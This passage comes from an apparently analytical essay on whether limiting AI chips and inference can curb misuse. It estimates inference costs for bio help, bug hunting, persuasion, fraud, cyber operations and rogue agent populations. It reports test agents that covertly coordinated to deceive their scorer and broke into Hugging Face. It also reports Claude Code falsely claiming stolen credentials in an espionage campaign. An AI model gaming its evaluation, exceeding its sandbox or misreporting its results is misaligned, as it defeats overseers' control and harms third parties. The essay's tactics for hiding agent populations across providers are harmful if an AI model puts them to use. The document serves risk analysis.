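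The number of copies also depends on the generation of the chips. Nvidia reports that its GB200 racks run Mistral Large 3 at up to ten times the performance of H200s, and at more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt when each user gets 40 tokens per second. Counting each user's stream as one copy, that would be 125,000 copies per megawatt. This is Nvidia's figure for its own product and is probably close to the best case. Even at a tenth of that rate, a facility far smaller than the 25-megawatt training clusters Sastry and colleagues had in mind could run a large number of copies.

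### The first copy and the next thousand

The first copy is by far the most expensive, because whoever runs it has to pay for the whole minimum deployment. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server with eight chips has to generate about 17,000 tokens per second continuously before it is cheaper than buying the same output from Mistral at $2.10 per million tokens. This implies a rent of about $129 an hour. A single copy on that server costs the full $129 an hour, while ten copies cost $12.90 each and 320 cost about 40 cents each.

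Once a server is running one copy, running up to 320 adds almost nothing to the cost. After that, the cost rises in steps of one server, and each additional thousand copies takes 25 chips, which together cost about $400 an hour. The 40,000 copies in the example would need 125 servers and cost roughly $16,000 an hour.

This makes it hard to allow small-scale use while preventing mass use. The smallest server that can run the 8-bit version of Large 4 can also run hundreds of copies of it, at least with short inputs. An inspector who finds eight chips can't tell from the hardware whether the owner is running one copy or 300.

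Avoiding the developer's filters also costs less per copy as the number of copies grows. At Mistral's price for output, fifty tokens per second cost about 38 cents an hour. Someone who runs ten copies on a rented server pays more than thirty times that per copy, while someone who runs 320 pays hardly more than Mistral's price. Digital Matters concludes that running the model oneself makes sense "when data cannot leave your systems, not as a way to save money." Criminals have the same reason as hospitals to keep their data private, and those who run enough copies pay little extra to do so.

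The comparison counts only output, but agents read much more than they write. If an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, Mistral would also charge $17.50 for input per million tokens of output, or $1.75 if all the input were cached. A rented server would then break even at a much lower output, possibly well before it is full, although long inputs also slow it down.

### Global capacity and demand

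Epoch AI estimated the potential output of the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of all AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with short inputs, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens and 500 million with inputs of 128,000. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, that is between 10 million and 400 million copies.

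The estimate depends on many assumptions, such as the choice of model and the efficiency of the software, and Epoch AI published it in a series of more informal pieces that represent only their authors' views. It is still good enough to show how small a share of the chips someone misusing a model would need. The 1,000 chips in the example are about one in 3,500 of those counted. A million copies of Large 4 at the assumed throughput would take 25,000 chips, or 0.7%. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, a million copies of Kimi K2.6 would take a tenth of all the chips counted. Agents that process long inputs are therefore much harder to hide among ordinary customers than the same number of simple chatbots.

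Demand is harder to estimate. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Epoch AI assumes that about 130 million of these are output. The research firm Exponential View puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion per second, counting both input and output. Epoch AI estimates how much people might want at current prices by looking at software engineers, who use AI most intensively. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, of which output was perhaps 1 million tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million tokens of output from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

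The upper figure is what demand might be if habits at one rich company became universal, not a measurement of present demand. It is eight times what the chips could deliver with the longest inputs. With the shortest inputs and the lower figure, the chips could deliver 100 times the demand.

Capacity is growing 3.4-fold per year, in line with total computing power, while memory bandwidth is growing slightly faster, at 4.1-fold. Google's token volume and the total across all providers have both been growing about tenfold per year, although nobody outside the companies knows how many of these tokens come from small, cheap models. If these trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year. Even the hundredfold surplus would disappear in a little over four years, and a shortage may already have begun for agents with long inputs. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens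 from large models to rise as a result.

### Whether scarcity limits misuse

A chip shortage reduces what someone misusing a model on a fixed budget can do. At 40 cents an hour per copy, $10,000 a day pays for about 1,000 copies. If rents tripled, it would pay for about 350. Higher rents could make spam and other harmful uses that depend on volume and earn little per message unprofitable.

But scarcity may well drive out more harmless users than harmful ones, because a higher price deters those who gain least from each token, whether or not they do harm. A gang that expects a large ransom from each successful attack can outbid a school or a small business. Anyone who needs only a few good answers will hardly notice the higher price, just as with longer reasoning.

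Misusers can also respond to higher rents by moving to smaller models, as Epoch AI expects ordinary users to do. GLM-5.3-Flash has a little over a third of Large 4's active parameters, so switching to it would offset most of a threefold rise in rents. The price matters even less to people who use stolen accounts, and those who own their chips pay no rent, though they give up what they could earn by renting them out. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies leave a lot of the world's AI compute to others.

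Shortages could also help indirectly. A provider with spare chips loses revenue when it turns away a suspicious customer, but one with other customers waiting can rent the same chips to one of them and lose little or nothing. This makes the cost premise easier to satisfy. Some companies already ration by means other than price. Anthropic, for instance, has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, though to manage demand rather than to keep out misusers.

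So scarcity alone mostly raises the price of misuse. It would limit misusers as a group only if providers allocated chips partly by who the customers are and what they want to do, which would require them to recognize harmful customers.

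## Which harms need a lot of computing and which do not

The scale premise holds that harm grows with inference. One way to test it is to ask what would happen to each kind of harm if the user had one-hundredth as much computing.

### The hundredfold test

A regulator or chip owner could cut a user's inference by capping their chip time or raising its price. If the price rises 100-fold, the user must either pay 100 times as much or use a hundredth of the inference. So the test has to include both how much the harm shrinks with less inference and whether the user could afford to pay more. The harm from spam falls in proportion to the number of messages, but if each message costs almost nothing, the spammer may pay the higher price.

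Inference can contribute to harm in four ways. Some harms require only a few good answers from a model. Others depend on searching through many possibilities, reaching many people, or carrying out an operation with many steps. A single crime can combine these, for example when an attacker searches for a software flaw and then uses it to spend days inside a network.

Few sources report how much the inference for a harmful act costs. The figures marked as estimates are based on Ergo's prices of $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, and on the assumption that an open-weight model could do the work as well as the closed models that researchers mostly tested. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

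### A few good answers

The usual example is help toward a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with relevant laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus. The materials were harmless, and participants received training only in safety and the basics of using a language model. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

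The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

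The heaviest user in the trial got through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost an estimated $4.20 at most at Ergo's prices. At the throughput assumed earlier, a server with eight chips could generate that many tokens in a minute and a half. Hong and colleagues compared token use with success only for growing cells, and participants who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed. The result is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but it fits the difficulties participants had. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

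After a hundredfold price rise, the heaviest user's bill would be $420, which anyone seriously trying to build a weapon would pay.

More inference could still improve the answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far larger token budgets than benchmarks normally allow. On hard medical questions, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 8 percentage points without feedback on whether answers were right, and about 15 with it. Neither test measures help with weapons. But 5 million tokens cost at most $15, or $1,500 after the price rise, so expensive chips would be little obstacle even to a user who wants the best possible answer. Ord made this exception for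 actors with only a handful of tasks.

Controls on chips are therefore nearly useless against this kind of harm, unless they keep the user from running a capable model at all. Controls on the physical steps look more promising, because a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied.

### Searching for flaws

Finding flaws in software is a matter of repeated attempts, most of which fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

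chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The effect of a hundredfold cut in the number of attempts depends on p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a rare flaw turns up once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, but ten have only a 1% chance. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, one is usually enough, and most of the money spent on making 100 attempts instead is wasted.

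*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the first type. Anthropic's researchers ran the company's model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. With only ten runs, the researchers would probably have found nothing or one minor flaw.

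Inference also matters within a single attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking puzzles and lets them use up to 50 million tokens on each. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found that all ten models tested on these puzzles were still improving at the limit.

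The effect can also be expressed as the length of the tasks models can solve, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models can solve tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on 50 million. Cutting the budget twentyfold thus shortens the tasks they can solve about sevenfold. If the same relationship held at smaller budgets, a hundredfold cut from 50 million tokens would shorten them from 14 hours to an estimated 40 minutes. AISI attributes the contrast with medical questions to feedback. A model can run an attack, see whether it worked, and try something else, but it can't easily check a medical opinion.

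So search supports the scale premise, but it costs little. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If prices rose a hundredfold, an average run would cost $1,000 and the OpenBSD search up to $2 million. A state could still afford that search but most criminals could not, though a gang with one valuable target might pay for a few runs. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, in the trade publication Help Net Security, reports that Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack for less than $2,000 of inference, which would be less than $200,000 after the same price rise.

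Better models can cancel out a cut in attackers' computing power. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned known crashes into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, managed two. An attacker with the older model would need about 90 times as many attempts for the same number of successes. Help Net Security cautions that Anthropic ran this test itself, with some of Firefox's defenses removed, and that nobody has independently replicated it. But AISI's results support the same conclusion. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest hacking puzzles, each of which takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Open-weight models trail by several months, so a limit on chips that holds back attackers today may do much less once the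 next generation of weights is public.

(Defenders can run the same searches to fix flaws before anyone uses them, which makes it costly to restrict search for everybody.)

### Reaching many people

Fraud and mass persuasion fit the scale premise best, but they are also where intuition about computing goes most wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans ranged from online crowd workers to debating champions, and many had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Discussing a British policy question with a model raised people's agreement with the model's position by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with chatting about something else. The debaters raised agreement with their position by about 8 points and the crowd workers by about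 5. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The models wrote 294 words per reply, or about 1,760 words per conversation, which is roughly 2,350 tokens. Before each reply a model also has to read its instructions and the conversation so far, which adds up to perhaps 10,000 tokens. The cost of reaching a million people can then be estimated as follows:

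- writing: 2.35 billion tokens at $3 per million, about $7,000
- reading: 10 billion tokens at $1 per million, $10,000

The total is about $17,000, or 1.7 cents per person. It would roughly double if the model also generated 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply. Without that reasoning, one server with eight chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could produce all the text for a million victims in 41 hours.

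Paying crowd workers £12 an hour, as in the study, would cost about £2.8 million for the same million conversations, and the workers would be far less persuasive than the model. If inference became 100 times more expensive, the model would cost $1.7 million, still less than the crowd workers. At that price, someone with only the original $17,000 would reach just 10,000 people, though they could reach more by having the model write less. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write replies of about 55 words at human speed, the models kept roughly 70% of their effect with less than a fifth of the words.

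Persuading people in an experiment is easier than persuading the public. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, while a propagandist has to find a million people willing to chat with a stranger for 14 minutes. Online platforms can also limit a model's reach by blocking fake accounts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, mostly about ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a propagandist might have to repeat the conversations. Repeating them every month for a year would cost about $200,000 in inference, which is still a small sum for a political campaign, so access to people and their attention is a tighter limit than chips.

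Fraud can be cheaper still because most recipients never answer. A million opening messages of 150 words each would cost about $600 to write. If one person in a thousand replied, and the model used a million tokens on each conversation, the conversations would cost at most another $3,000. The total would be less than $4 per reply, or $360 if prices rose a hundredfold. The higher price would end scams that earn a few dollars from each person who replies, but not those that empty a victim's savings account. These are estimates, and the donation experiment is only weak evidence about fraud, since the participants gave to a genuine charity and knew how much they could lose.

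### Long operations

The best-documented example of a long operation is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

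The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the copies did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the copies spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also made the operation less efficient by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

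Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens, but simulated attacks give a rough idea. AISI built a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over fully and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A later version succeeded in six of ten. No model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundredfold cut from 100 million to 1 million would have stopped all of them. However, the network had no defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms.

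At Ergo's prices, 100 million tokens cost between $100 and $300, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Dividing by the later version's success rate gives $170 to $500 per successful takeover. If GTG-1002 used 100 million tokens on each of 30 targets, the inference would have cost between $3,000 and $9,000.

Another estimate starts from the rate of requests. Anthropic observed several operations per second at the busiest times. If the attackers had sent three requests per second around the clock for ten days, and the model had read 25,000 tokens and written 1,000 for each request, the bill would have been about $73,000. By Epoch AI's estimates for requests of that length, two Blackwell chips could have handled the work as part of a large, efficient system. Even this generous estimate suggests that one server would have been enough.

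A hundredfold cut in compute would have hurt the operation badly if the attackers had no way around it, because one to four hours of work would have taken four to seventeen days. But a hundredfold price rise would have brought the bill to between $300,000 and $7.3 million, which a state can pay for valuable secrets. It could also use more people. At 100 times the price, a takeover of AISI's network would cost $17,000 to $50,000, probably more than a skilled attacker would charge for 20 hours of work. For long operations, expensive inference mostly removes the advantage of using AI and leaves attackers with the abilities they had before.

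### Chips and deadlines

In all four kinds of harm, one server can do a surprising amount if it has enough time. The number of chips depends on the deadline as well as on the amount of work:

chips = number of acts × tokens per act ÷ (tokens per second per chip × seconds available)

Holding the million conversations within an hour, for instance on the evening before an election, would take about 330 chips instead of eight. Trying to break into 10,000 networks, using 100 million tokens on each, would take a trillion tokens. With requests like those assumed for GTG-1002, one chip can read and write about 44,000 tokens per second, so nine chips could make all the attempts in a month. Making them in one day, before defenders could warn each other and fix the same vulnerability, would take about 260 chips, and making them in one hour would take about 6,300. Inputs of 128,000 tokens would more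 than double these chip counts.

A provider would notice a customer who suddenly wanted thousands of chips, but probably wouldn't notice one who rented a single server for a month. Control over chips is therefore better at slowing down mass attacks than at preventing them. Slowing an attack helps when the harm depends on surprise or on acting faster than people can respond, as it might with many AI agents working at once. It helps less against fraudsters, who have little reason to hurry because they can go on for years.

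Harder tasks also need much more inference. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. At Ergo's prices a billion tokens cost between $1,000 and $3,000, so ten thousand separate week-long projects would cost at least $10 million, enough for the attacker's budget to matter even without a deadline. So far AISI has found this pattern only in hacking and software engineering.

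### The worst harms and the likeliest ones

People who worry most about pandemics have good reason to be disappointed by this kind of control. Hong and colleagues note that AI companies and governments count biological misuse among the most important emerging risks of AI. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people amounts to an expected 10,000 deaths a year. If most of the expected harm comes from a few good answers from a model, even perfect control of every data center would leave most of the danger in place as long as attackers could run a capable model elsewhere. Such control might even do harm by making governments feel safer about the release of dangerous weights.

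Others focus on harms that are already happening, and think a measure that makes common crimes slower or less profitable is worthwhile even if it does nothing about pandemics. The espionage campaign was real, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold conversations with voters. There is no comparable record of a language model enabling a biological attack. The laboratory trial is also mildly reassuring about how much models could help beginners in mid-2025, though Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

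These views differ mostly in their priorities, and both are compatible with the evidence on computing. Biological misuse is a reason to test models before release and to control laboratory materials, whatever governments do about chips. The more likely harms often need little computing too, which is a harder problem for supporters of chip control. Their case is strongest for rare flaws that take thousands of attempts to find, for low-profit fraud, and for attacks on many targets at once.

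The table gives the cost of an example of each kind and the effect of a hundredfold cut.

| Kind of harm | Example | Inference used | Effect of a hundredfold cut or price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few good answers | Advice on laboratory work | Up to 1.4 million tokens per person (reported), at most $4.20 (estimate) | Almost none, since the user can pay $420 |
| Search | A thousand runs to find flaws in OpenBSD | Less than $20,000 (reported) | Large for rare flaws, small if most attempts succeed |
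| Volume | Persuasive conversations with a million people | 12 billion tokens, $17,000 (estimate) | 10,000 people reached for the same money, or a bill of $1.7 million |
| Long operations | Takeover of a small simulated network | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt (reported), $100 to $300 (estimate) | Failure under a strict cap, but a state can pay the higher price |

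## Populations of autonomous agents and their need for chips

Control over chips should work best against a large population of autonomous agents, because agents need chip time for as long as they operate and stop if they lose it. A growing population needs more chip time every month.

### How large a population can grow

The limit on the size of a population is

copies ≤ computing the population commands ÷ computing each copy uses

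By the earlier estimates, 1,000 chips can run 40,000 copies with short inputs, at 40 cents an hour per copy. If each copy reads 128,000 tokens at a time, as an agent working on a long project might, the same chips can run only about 2,900 copies, at about $5.60 an hour per copy.

A company or a government can pay for agents that earn nothing. A population without a backer has to cover its own rent, so it can grow only while the average copy earns more than it costs to run. If it spends all its income on the next month's rent, then

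copies next month = copies this month × (income per copy ÷ cost per copy)

A population that starts with 3,200 copies on ten rented servers would owe about $930,000 a month in rent, or 40 cents an hour per copy. If each copy earns 50 cents an hour, the population grows by a quarter every month and fills 1,000 chips in about a year, but at 30 cents it shrinks by a quarter every month. If the work requires the longest inputs, 50 cents an hour covers less than a tenth of a copy's rent, and more than nine-tenths of the copies disappear after the first month.

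The minimum deployment makes it hard to start small, because a lone copy has to earn the whole server's rent of $129 an hour.

Income per copy probably falls as the population grows, because each new copy has to find work that pays as much as the work existing copies already do. Lawful companies can run the same open-weight model on servers rented at the same price, without spending anything on hiding. Competition among them pushes the price of routine work down toward their cost of doing it, and at that price a population that also has to pay for hiding loses money. Lawful companies don't compete for income from crime, and one ransom of $1 million would pay for a full server for almost eleven months.

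Even a successful population of autonomous agents would be tiny beside the lawful ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 8.6 million Blackwell chips, so 1,000 chips were about 0.012% of it. Renting 1,000 chips for a year costs $141 million. Renting 1% of the stock would cost about $12 billion a year, if the price didn't rise and nobody checked the source of the money. The stock is also growing about 3.4-fold per year, so a population has to grow by 11% a month just to keep its share.

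### Who can switch the agents off

Agents can get their computing in three ways, and different people can take it away in each.

Developer-hosted agents run on chips that the model's developer owns or rents, either for its own research or to serve customers. The developer can shut these agents down at any time, and so can its cloud provider if it rents the chips.

Self-hosted agents run open or stolen weights on chips that their operator rents or owns, so the model's developer has no control over the agents. A compute provider can cut off agents running on its chips by ending the rental. If the operator owns the chips, stopping the agents takes someone with power over the operator or the building, such as the police or the electricity company. An agent could in principle be its own operator by renting chips with money it has earned.

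An account-based agent consists of instructions, a file of memories and a small program on an ordinary computer. The program sends requests over the internet to a company that serves a model, and acts on the replies. The agent needs neither weights nor AI chips of its own, so the minimum deployment does not apply to it. At Mistral's prices for Large 4, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes costs about 69 cents an hour if all the input is cached and $3.53 if none is. Running only one copy does not raise the price per copy. The company that serves the model can stop the agent by closing the account, if it can identify the agent among its customers. But the agent's files survive, so it can carry on with a new account, another company's model or open weights on a rented server.

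The limit on population size holds in all three arrangements, but they differ in whether the people who can recognize the agents can also stop them. A developer that hosts its own agents has the chips, the weights and the records of what the agents did, so it should be able to do both easily.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by asking a model to break into a program through a particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examine the records on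 its premises.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service for distributing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together to find a way to deceive the program they believed would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about the scoring.

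The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers (parts of the system that Hugging Face uses to serve datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours.

The number of agents seems to have mattered. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The decisive discoveries came from individuals, though. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later the first weakness, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to follow it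 up. The population made the search broader and the response to each discovery faster. (Wijk and colleagues relied on AI models to analyze most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that these models made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.)

OpenAI has not published the size of its models, so we can only roughly estimate how many chips the agents needed. Suppose each agent used as much computing as a copy of Kimi K2.6 with inputs of between 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, and wrote 50 tokens per second without a break. The 700 attacking agents would then have needed between 21 and 241 chips, which would cost roughly $24,000 to $280,000 to rent for three days. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI's research model may need more computing than Kimi K2.6, or lower, because not all 700 agents were running at once. Even 241 chips would be about one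 part in 36,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

The agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, which the company controlled regardless of whether it owned or rented the chips. During the attack they also ran commands on other people's machines, but they still depended on OpenAI's test runs to decide what to do next. The attack faded partly because those runs ended. Many had finished by the morning of July 12, including the runs of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified.

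Some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days, and OpenAI found that those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A tighter cap on inference per agent, which OpenAI could have set at any time, might have made the incident smaller.

Stopping the agents on purpose took much longer. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alarm about earlier agents. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over the software service, and they shut it down, but the tests resumed two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, a day after another alarm.

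OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, cut the research environment's outgoing network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 it had shut down the known workloads of that family of research models and locked away their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference with the main model involved and with models derived from it. It found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29.

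The recognition premise failed where it should have been easiest to satisfy. OpenAI had complete control over the weights and the compute, and it could read the agents' reasoning. Yet it did not begin stopping them until a week after the attack was over, and it then needed nine more days to find the last version.

Cutting off the agents' compute also leaves in place whatever they have already made or stolen. On July 19, agents based on a different research model came across material that earlier agents had left in the software service and used it to regain administrator access.

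### The same population on scattered hardware

With open weights, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have needed between 35 and 414 chips, or five to 52 servers, under the same assumptions. An operator could rent each server from a different company. Each company would see one customer with one server, and none would have the records that let OpenAI and the outside investigators reconstruct the incident. Nobody could restrict access to the weights either, and a replacement server could download a model the size of Ergo in an hour or two.

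Spreading the servers across companies has drawbacks for the operator. The agents have to communicate over the public internet, where others may notice or block them, and every rental leaves a payment record. Each extra company also raises the chance that one of them checks its customers properly.

Compute providers wouldn't have to find every server to make the population shrink. If they shut down a share s of the copies each month before those copies have earned anything, then

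copies next month = copies this month × (1 − s) × (income per copy ÷ cost per copy)

If each copy of an agent costs 40 cents an hour to run and earns 50, the population shrinks once providers catch more than 20% of it a month. That threshold rises to 50% if each copy earns twice what it costs, and to 90% if it earns ten times what it costs. Modest enforcement could therefore limit a population funded by routine paid work, while one funded by ransoms could survive the loss of most of its servers. A population with savings or a rich backer can replace its losses whatever it earns.

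Eliminating a population of agents is much harder than shrinking it, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough money for one server can start again.

OpenAI expects outside attackers to build groups of agents like the one in July and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and it describes some of this work as preliminary. But if the result is right, much of the restraint came from the instructions and software rather than the weights, and attackers who host a model on their own servers can leave them out.

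### Tests of self-replication

OpenAI's staff started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a population could do without human operators only if its agents could set up new copies themselves. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills this would take, which are obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, first used it on five leading models. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly.

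AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations over two years. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60%. Those two did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

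AISI nevertheless judged models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A real agent would have to complete the steps one after another without anyone noticing, and each step would be harder than its simplified version in the test. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own initiative. AISI's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

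A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps in a sequence would complete all four only 13% of the time. Five attempts would give it about an even chance of at least one success. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, but a real failure might alert a provider or use up the agent's money.

The results also predate the models of 2026 and are less reassuring now for two reasons. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its own weights, so it can skip one of the four steps. And Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate*, on research that Anthropic published, reports that stronger models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, spreading mainly to poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps. AISI's caution about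 simplified tests applies here too, but the objection that models can do only the separate steps no longer holds.

### Whether a small population matters

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argues that people concerned with AI safety pay too little attention to agents that copy themselves and adapt in the wild. Segerie wants them to prioritize a nonproliferation treaty because he thinks a point of no return is approaching. He fears that such agents would become something like an endemic virus. Nobody can switch off every computer in the world, and the copies that survived each removal attempt would tend to be the ones best at hiding and earning money.

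Skeptics answer that lawful users have nearly all the chips. An unauthorized population would have to evade the police and keep replacing lost servers. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a tiny fraction of their computing power. The more work it did and the more money it spent, the easier it would be to find. Skeptics concede that AI far more capable than people might manage all this. They also doubt that natural selection would help the agents much, since many lineages in nature die out.

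Skeptics can also argue from the growth condition that an agent able to pay for the chips it rents could also make a profit for a person. Companies will therefore probably run large populations of self-supporting agents well before any population operates independently, and authorities can reach a company through its address and bank account. These companies would also compete with any unauthorized agents for the same work.

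People who expect rogue agents to survive can accept most of this, because their argument doesn't require the agents to get even 5% of the world's chips. They point out that many chips are already in places that nobody tracks, and that some countries may choose lax rules. A population split into dozens of independent groups might be as hard to eliminate as an insurgency or a network of hackers. Its mere presence could also make it harder for governments to agree to slow AI development and to keep that agreement.

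Capability per chip also keeps rising, because newer chips run more copies and newer models do more with each copy. A population limited to 1,000 chips could therefore do more damage every year, even as its share of the world's computing fell. Defenders' chips improve in the same way, but that helps only where defenders use them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether damage depends on a population's share of computing or on its absolute size. The share matters in a contest with opponents who also use AI, such as a market or a well-defended network. Absolute size matters more against a hospital with old software, whose defenses don't improve when the rest of the world buys more chips. The skeptics are probably right that an unauthorized population would stay small as long as governments and providers made a moderate effort to limit it. A small population might still do harm, since the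 attack on Hugging Face may have taken fewer than 250 chips.

That attack is an imperfect guide to what a self-hosted population could do. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model from a leading developer, without the usual safeguards, while self-hosted agents would mostly have to use open-weight models. According to the data that AISI cites, open-weight models in 2025 were four months behind on a general index and eight months behind on a measure of long tasks, possibly because long autonomous work is harder for them. The longer gap is more relevant to a population of agents. Defenders have some months to prepare for each new level of ability before the weights are available to anyone.

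The incident also supports the skeptics' long-standing argument that the agents to worry about most are the ones people deploy deliberately, with plenty of computing and access to sensitive systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to earn money, rent servers or hide from a provider. OpenAI had given them their chips, and the only limit on their numbers was how many it chose to run.

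## Small-scale use on hardware nobody controls

The hardware premise fails wherever someone can do harmful work on a machine that no compute provider owns, such as a home gaming computer or a small office server. Nobody can refuse service to the users of these machines, so the only limits are which models the machines can run and how fast.

### The lag on a single gaming card

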